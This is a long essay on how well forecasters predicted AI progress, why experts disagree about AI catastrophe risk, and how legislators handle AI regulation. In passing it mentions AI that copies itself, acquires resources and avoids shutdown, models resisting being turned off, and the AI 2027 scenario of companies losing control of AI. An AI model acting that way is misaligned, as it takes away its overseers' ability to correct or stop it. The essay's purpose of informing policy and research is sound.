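Both groups underestimated AI progress, but four results are weaker evidence than they look. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' estimates would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. But faster progress in language models made all four more likely, and if they tended to happen together, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%.

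Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that forecasting experts disagree about how to interpret the underestimates of AI progress from 2022 to 2026. Some see them as one big mistake that needn't continue. Others suspect that superforecasters' usual method works badly for AI. Superforecasters start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for what is different now, so their forecasts make little allowance for a sudden change of pace.

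The participants weren't simply pessimistic about technology, since the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Combining everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but they still showed no clear advantage over the trend rule.

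These forecasts might still have been useful to a government. In the earlier example, where acting costs 1, the harm costs 100 and evidence has a 50% chance of coming in time, acting is better than waiting if the danger's probability is above about 2%. Suppose that AI able to win Olympiad gold by 2025 had posed such a danger. Even the superforecasters' 2.3% would have narrowly justified acting. If the harm had cost 20, the threshold would have been about 9.5%, and a government relying on either group would have waited.

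### Newer forecasts

A different group forecast AI test scores for 2025 much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited them mostly through X and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The organisers gave them the best result so far on each question and asked what the best result would be at the end of 2025.

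| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
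| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters' biggest error on a test was in cybersecurity, where a warning would have been most useful. Some had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. The forecasters also underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities. Many assumed revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold.

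The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

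The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 14% means solving about two and 33% means solving five. The experts were clearly too cautious, but what looks like five years of progress in a few weeks was a difference of about three problems. According to a note under the institute's post, when the survey began the best models had each solved one problem and had solved three between them. The website also changes its problems over time, so a later model could score lower on a different set.

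In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with the 1.5 hours AI had reached when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the measured task length had risen by more than four fifths of the increase the experts expected by December.

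The experts' forecast matches a doubling time of about seven months, METR's original estimate. The four-month doubling time suggested by later estimates would have led to a time horizon of about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. A forecaster who follows the advice to extrapolate the trend therefore still has to decide which trend to use.

Another forecast may soon prove too low. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the expert panel had earlier put the chance at 60% by 2040.

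On 21 November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. The claim doesn't settle the forecast, because other mathematicians have to check the proof and people may disagree about whether a proof found by a person working with AI counts as AI solving the problem.

### Forecasts that were too fast

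Not everyone has underestimated AI progress. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when a single system will first be "weakly general". To qualify, the system must pass for human in a text conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game quickly. In the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, the median forecast was about 2025 or 2026. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028.

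Part of this delay may come from the tests themselves. A company gains little by proving that its best model can learn an old video game, so AI might be able to pass all four tests before anyone shows that it can. But the forecasters knew what the tests were, and a government that planned around the 2023 date would have prepared at least two years early.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. It describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and lose control of the resulting AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later compared the scenario with events and judged that progress was 65–75% as fast as they had predicted. If that pace held, something they expected after 24 months would happen after 32 to 37 months.

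A legislature that needs 24 months to pass a law would benefit from a warning that puts the date 8 to 13 months too early, as long as it didn't give up when that date passed. It would be worse off with a forecast that put the date too late by the same amount. But repeated early warnings can make people stop listening, and a government may have adopted costly measures in the meantime. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates had become slightly earlier, and it didn't conclude that the danger was receding.

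### Why test scores say little about danger

Forecasters in the 2025 survey did worse on questions about OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Under OpenAI's rules, a model could be rated high either for helping an expert invent a new kind of threat or for giving real help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters correctly thought the first would be hard, but wrongly thought the second wouldn't happen.

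A test score can be a poor guide to how well a model can do AI research. RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure this ability, uses tidy tasks with quick feedback. Epoch AI points out that real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A government could therefore have had an almost perfect forecast of the RE-Bench score and still not have known how close AI was to automating research.

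Forecasting AI test scores well doesn't help much in choosing whom to believe about larger questions. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected this later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no meaningful correlation with how much danger people expected by 2100.

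Forecasters have predicted AI's test scores better than its real effects, probably in part because they had good test data to extrapolate. Epoch AI therefore recommends collecting more data on AI's real effects. Consistent records of AI incidents would help.

### Why dates for general AI differ so much

Median forecasts for something like general AI range from 2028 to 2050. Most of them concern different events.

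| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes the four tests for weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| AI Digest's respondents, survey on 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | About 2030 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, which include assembling a model car | October 2032 |
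| Superforecasters on the expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 |
| Experts on the panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Differing definitions explain some of the spread. On Metaculus, harder tests make the forecast date about four years later. The expert panel's definition is demanding because a commercial system must meet it in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one would disqualify it. In each occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

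The panel's dates also look earlier than they are because they depend on a condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's date of 2050 for a 50% chance applies only if that happens. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The panel's date for a 75% chance was 2065, so the overall chance by then is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057.

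The AI Digest's respondents named a harder target than the panel did, seemingly including physical work, yet expected it about twenty years sooner. The two groups therefore disagree in a way that different definitions can't explain. People who answer a survey about AI because they follow an AI newsletter are likely to expect faster progress than economists or professional forecasters.

The wording of a question can hide such disagreement. An earlier wave asked the panel to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so anyone who expected much less had no suitable answer. The question also asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, but the institute's report first presented the answers as ordinary probabilities and corrected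 this after criticism.

A government would do better to ask about a specific AI ability that should change its policy. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. That could happen long before AI can do every office job, and it is more directly relevant to an intelligence explosion.

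### Whether AI can make better forecasts

Getting forecasts on many specific questions used to be expensive. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If the cheap forecasts are good, an official could get one whenever a strange test result came in, which might shorten the interpreting stage.

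The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI and human forecasters on a test called ForecastBench. Some questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices, and others come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future* that superforecasters still had a modest lead over AI in an earlier round. They mention that the statistician Nate Silver had expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two.

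Cowen seems to have been closer. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Five months earlier, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat superforecasters' score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

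Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the institute admits that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human scores get older. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, adds that forecasters could see the market price on market questions, and that none of the 527 tested had clearly beaten it. A system could therefore do quite well on these questions by copying the price.

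Live contests compare AI systems with current human forecasts rather than old ones. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best human forecasters, but a later comparison used ten of Metaculus's professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported that they had beaten a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025 the humans had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals in the summer 2026 comparison still beat every individual AI system.

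This is strong evidence that AI is good at forecasting ordinary events a few months ahead. But the cup covers only about four months, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check their predictions over several years. Developers can test a system on past events instead, but *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that the results of such tests haven't reliably held up in live contests. A model may also have learned the outcomes from its training data.

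Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 independent disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 5% chance. The chance that none happens is 82% under the first forecast (0.99^20) and 36% under the second (0.95^20). If none happens, both forecasters can say the result fits their forecasts, although one thinks each disaster is five times as likely. It would take many more questions to tell which forecaster is more accurate, and there aren't many comparable AI disasters to ask about.

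A government would also want to know how much a policy would reduce a danger, which is a conditional question ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on such questions. The experts it spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on them. The institute is now studying conditional forecasting with a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay a game with one decision changed and compare the results.

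AI systems that make forecasts also seem to underestimate AI progress, as humans tend to. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that instructing a system to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the system just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

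## Whether expert disagreement about AI risk holds back policy

Legislators can't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, so they have to ask experts, who disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) mentions two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero.

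Field compares scepticism about AI risk to the scepticism about climate science that delayed policy. If the comparison holds, expert disagreement lengthens the agreeing stage, and reducing that disagreement would be a good way to shorten the response lag.

### How far apart the estimates are

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed invitations to nearly 20,000 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and about 10% responded. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

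Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

The median doubled from 5% in the 2023 survey, but this probably overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

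Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers in the 2023 survey each got one of several versions of the question. Those asked about a disaster from AI advances in general gave a median of 5%, while those asked only about disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI gave a median of 10%. The second kind of disaster is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Many researchers probably made up a number on the spot and found the danger easier to imagine when the question described a specific way for things to go wrong.

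Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by noting that all three versions of the question produced a median of 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on one odd wording, but all three versions could share the bias Dietterich objects to.

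Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a similar question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who go to an event about AI risk are presumably more worried than most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias in surveys of researchers, which may include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

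Much of the remaining spread comes from asking about different events. The next table combines the AI Impacts result with estimates from two other sources. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the figures for the 2022 forecasting tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives those for its expert panel in May and June 2026.

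| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts on the panel, 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
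| Experts on the panel, 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters on the panel, 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 70% |

Superforecasters gave a lower estimate than experts for extinction but a higher one for the smaller disaster, so calling them sceptics about AI risk in general would be misleading.

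In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey behind MIT's ranking of AI risks, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. But they counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. The institute's panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at between 0.08% and 1%, depending on how fast AI improves. A legislator who heard both estimates described as the chance of "catastrophe", without the definitions, could greatly overestimate how much the two groups disagree.

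### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues had people with opposing views on AI risk argue for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. They recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and given good reasons. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between their views shouldn't be taken as typical of experts.

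The participants debated on an online forum and in video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

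Even this small change was not entirely due to arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

People in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

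The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if there were such a finding, and the concerned group would worry less if there weren't. But they expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

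Evidence can be useful to a government without bringing experts closer together. Suppose everyone agrees that an incident is 17 times as likely to happen if AI will eventually cause a catastrophe as if it won't. After the incident, a sceptic who started at 0.12% should move to about 2%, and a concerned person who started at 20% should move to about 81%. The gap between them grows from about 20 points to 79. But in the earlier example, where the harm was 100 times the loss from acting and evidence had a 50% chance of coming in time, acting early became better than waiting at roughly 2%. The incident therefore reduces their disagreement about whether to act, because it brings the sceptic to about the point of favouring early action, which the concerned person already favoured.

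The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may be the sort of real-world demonstration the sceptics said they wanted. The institute's panel made its forecasts a month earlier, so the forecasts can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Sceptics may disagree because they haven't heard the arguments. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics, after emailing 1,090. He found that 63% had never heard of or knew only by name "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The figure was 33% for the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend.

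The least concerned people in the survey were also the least familiar with such ideas. They tended to see AI as a tool that people can always turn off, while the most concerned saw future AI as an agent that might resist. But familiarity may not cause concern. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers also scored very differently from everyone else, and they made up only about a tenth of the sample. The sceptics who debated for 80 hours learned the arguments well enough to summarise them but still weren't persuaded.

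Some disagreements are about facts. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) asks how hard it is to align a superintelligent AI, whether a misaligned one could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. Experiments on current models can answer parts of these questions, such as whether a model resists being turned off, but researchers can't yet test whether safety methods that work on today's models will work on a much more capable one.

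Experts also disagree about timelines. The two groups in the debate each gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years were close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Time will show who was right about timelines, but the answer may come too late to help governments.

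People's general worldviews are harder to change. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. No single test of an AI model can show which starting point is better, although a long series of surprises might persuade people.

New evidence can't settle disagreements about values and interests. Two people who agree on the size of a risk may still disagree about whether possible cures for diseases justify it and who should bear it. A researcher may play down a danger because their employer profits from the technology, or exaggerate it because worry brings in funding. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* mentions that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious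 of her statements because an AI company pays her.

Part of the disagreement is about how well society will respond. Some forecasters on the institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A low risk estimate is therefore a poor argument against regulation, because the expert may have assumed that governments will regulate.

### How disagreement could delay a law

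Expert disagreement could slow a legislature in three ways. Legislators might wait for the experts to agree, and this is where more agreement would help most. They might instead decide on other grounds and then cite whichever expert supports them. More agreement would then only take away an excuse, and they could find another. Or they might conclude that nobody knows anything and ignore all the experts, who would then have to regain the legislators' trust as well as agree.

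Nobody seems to have measured how often each of these happens with AI, but experiments on other subjects have tested how people respond when they learn that experts agree. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments, mostly about climate change and genetically modified food. Telling people about the scientific consensus raised their estimate of how much scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but moved their own beliefs toward the consensus by only 0.12. After such a message, the average person's belief is closer to the scientists' than the beliefs of about 55% of people who didn't get it, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

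The effect on policy may be even smaller. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested a message about the climate consensus on more than 10,000 people. The message improved people's understanding of the consensus and slightly strengthened their belief in climate change, but it had no clear direct effect on support for public action.

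Communicating a consensus can have larger practical effects when it concerns a specific decision. In *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues found that most people in the Czech Republic thought only about half of doctors trusted the vaccines, although 90% did. Correcting this mistake raised vaccination by about four percentage points, and the effect lasted for months.

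Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* that even a small sceptical minority of scientists could noticeably reduce Americans' support for environmental regulation. If that applies to AI, campaigners would need near-unanimity among experts, which they are very unlikely to get.

Legislators may be easier to persuade than the public. For *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), Nathan Lee gave American state and local policymakers established research findings on three policy debates. The policymakers changed both their beliefs and their policy preferences in the direction of the evidence, even when it went against their party's usual view. But researchers had findings to report on those questions, whereas anyone honestly briefing legislators on the probability of an AI catastrophe would have to tell them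 that experts disagree.

### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is the best-known case of prominent AI researchers publicly taking opposite sides on a proposed law. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue developers whose models caused a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it.

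Politicians cited experts who agreed with them. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, promoted Hinton's and Bengio's support. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, referred readers to Li in her statement against it.

But the legislature passed the bill by large majorities despite the disagreement. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he didn't ask for expert consensus on the danger first. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether a model was used in a risky setting.

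The experts disagreed about more than one question. LeCun dismissed the existential danger that motivated the bill, while Li worried mainly that the bill would hurt academics, small companies and developers who share their models openly. Someone could accept Hinton's estimate of the danger and still share Li's worry. LeCun also worked for Meta, which opposed the bill, as did several other large technology companies.

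Expert disagreement may have made the veto easier to defend, but we can't separate its effect from the effects of the companies' lobbying and Newsom's own objections. A governor who wanted to veto the bill could have found respected researchers to support him even if only a small minority of experts had opposed it.

### Laws that passed anyway

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to help work out better rules. Their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. SB 53 drew on that report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. New York passed the RAISE Act the same year, and Illinois later added SB 315. Researchers still disagreed about the chance of catastrophe, so legislators evidently didn't need a consensus to pass a law.

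A more demanding law may need more expert agreement. In the earlier example, a measure that costs 1 is worth taking early if the probability of the danger is above about 2%. If everything else stays the same, that threshold falls to about 0.2% for a measure that costs 0.1 and rises to about 18% for one that costs 10.

By these thresholds, a researcher in the 2024 survey who put the danger at 1% should support only the cheapest measure, one at 10% should support the first two, and one at 25% should support all three. They can therefore all agree on a cheap disclosure rule while disagreeing about a long halt to AI development. The sceptics in the 2023 debate, who put the danger at 0.12%, shouldn't support even the cheapest measure by these thresholds, but they might support it to help prevent smaller disasters. One of them also wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

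Expert disagreement could explain why the AI laws that passed mostly require companies to publish and report information. Industry resistance could also explain it, since companies fight expensive rules harder than cheap ones. Both explanations are probably partly right.

Surveys find similar agreement on particular measures. Field's respondents were divided on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, and 43% thought so. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

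In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters. The voters thought AI risks were more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and more strongly favoured slowing AI down. But more than half of each group wanted international treaties and organisations to manage the risks, and only about 15% of the experts and 26% of the voters wanted technology companies to do it. The researchers had emailed 8,000 experts, so the few who answered may not be typical.

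The US government has restricted access to AI models without waiting for experts to agree. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes.

### The statements of 2026

Researchers and company employees spoke out much more in 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, in interviews and in resignation statements. Altman's and Musk's support for Amodei's call narrowed the dispute among company leaders over whether to slow down, at least in public. There is much less evidence that their support narrowed the dispute among experts over how likely a disaster is.

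Experts who are worried about AI still give very different estimates of the risk. SMARTmania describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The organisation that published the interviews acknowledges that the interviewees aren't a representative sample. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton calls a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it.

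Other experts reject predictions of AI catastrophe. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks an AI system's attempt to make a deadly virus would probably fail, because a single step out of place ruins the result. Khlaaf disputes what counts as evidence, so more predictions from worried insiders won't change her mind. Xing's claim is about biology, and researchers could investigate it further.

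The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in a poll from early October, after the statements. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 30% thought it highly plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and only 8% thought it wasn't plausible at all. The sample is small, and because nobody asked the same people before the summer, we can't tell how many had changed their minds.

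People can also agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do. Irving considers Amodei's proposals too weak because he thinks companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own. This is a dispute about incentives, and a better estimate of the chance of extinction wouldn't resolve it.

### When disagreement is useful

Some disagreement protects a society from mistakes that everyone would otherwise share. Suppose 100 experts estimate a risk, and each is typically off by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the average is typically off by only about 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the experts read the same essays and talk to the same people, the average is typically off by about 7 points, so a hundred experts who influence each other may together be only modestly more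 accurate than one.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the best predictors of whether participants would change their minds about AI risk was whether their peers did. They think this is probably because people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information. That is sensible for each person, but there is a real danger that a whole group becomes very confident because of a few people's judgement. Pressing experts to present a united front would make this worse, and if they later turned out to be wrong, the public would have good reason to trust them less.

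A government can learn from expert disagreement without waiting for it to end. It can define the event precisely, ask experts for separate estimates before they confer, and publish the spread as well as the average. Asking people from different fields also helps, though it doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the chance of human extinction, yet both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve.

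## How well legislators and officials understand frontier AI

When experts disagree, legislators and officials have to decide whose advice to follow, which is harder if they don't understand the subject. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of what they know about frontier AI. A researcher might ask them, for example, whether a developer can predict all of a model's abilities before training it, or whether engineers write a chatbot's behaviour line by line.

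Zambia's parliament may have come closest to measuring how well legislators understand AI. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, the parliament surveyed all its members and staff to find out what AI training they needed. The survey found uneven knowledge of AI and large gaps in awareness of AI governance.

Researchers and journalists have measured how well informed legislators feel, whether they use AI, what policies they favour and what they say in public. Campaigners have also described what they noticed when they briefed legislators. A legislator could do well on any of these measures and still know little about frontier AI.

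### Feeling informed and using AI

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in 2022, and 504 in 2023 (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). Just over half didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI in their position, and about 30% did. Most thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to prepare.

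ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share of officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be bad rose from 35% to 55%. But Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in how officials expected AI to affect particular areas, such as jobs or surveillance. They surveyed different people each year, so they couldn't track whether individuals changed their minds. Still, officials seem to have become more worried about AI in general without changing their expectations about its specific effects.

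British MPs felt even less well informed. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll, only 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, while 44% felt optimistic about it. At least a fifth of MPs were therefore optimistic about AI without feeling they understood its implications.

People are poor judges of their own knowledge, so these figures could be wrong in either direction. Someone who has read a few articles may feel better informed than a specialist who knows how much is uncertain. The surveys also predate most of the models and all of the incidents that legislators now have to think about, and American townships will probably never regulate a frontier developer.

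In September 2026, reporters interviewed members of Congress and state governors for *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026). More than twenty said they rarely or never used AI, according to Digi24's Romanian summary, *Cine vrea să reglementeze IA în Statele Unite*. They included the chairs of the Senate's armed services and foreign relations committees. Frank Pallone, a leader of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, didn't think he had ever used it. Other members use AI every day. The reporters didn't interview a random sample, so we can't tell what share of Congress avoids it.

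KLCC's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026) reports that senators are allowed to use only the most basic AI tools.

Critics told Otterbein and colleagues that politicians can't grasp how fast AI is changing if they don't use it. That seems right for someone who has never seen a recent model work. But a person who uses only a weak tool can easily draw the wrong conclusion about what AI can do. Senator Tim Kaine said the only AI tool he uses summarises long email conversations and often gets them wrong. Ordinary use also reveals little about the most dangerous abilities. A senator could use a chatbot every day to edit speeches and never find out that a similar model can break into a company's computers.

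A small poll from Ohio suggests that legislators can use AI and still be unsure what to do about it. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* describes an anonymous six-question survey of the state's legislators on 2 March 2026, with 40 respondents. Most used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient, but 38% were undecided about whether the government should use AI more.

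The Ohio legislators also differed by party over who should regulate AI. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to do it and 7% wanted the state to, compared with 28% and 40% of Republicans. These percentages are consistent with a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7% is one person. None of the six questions tested what the respondents knew.

### What legislators want

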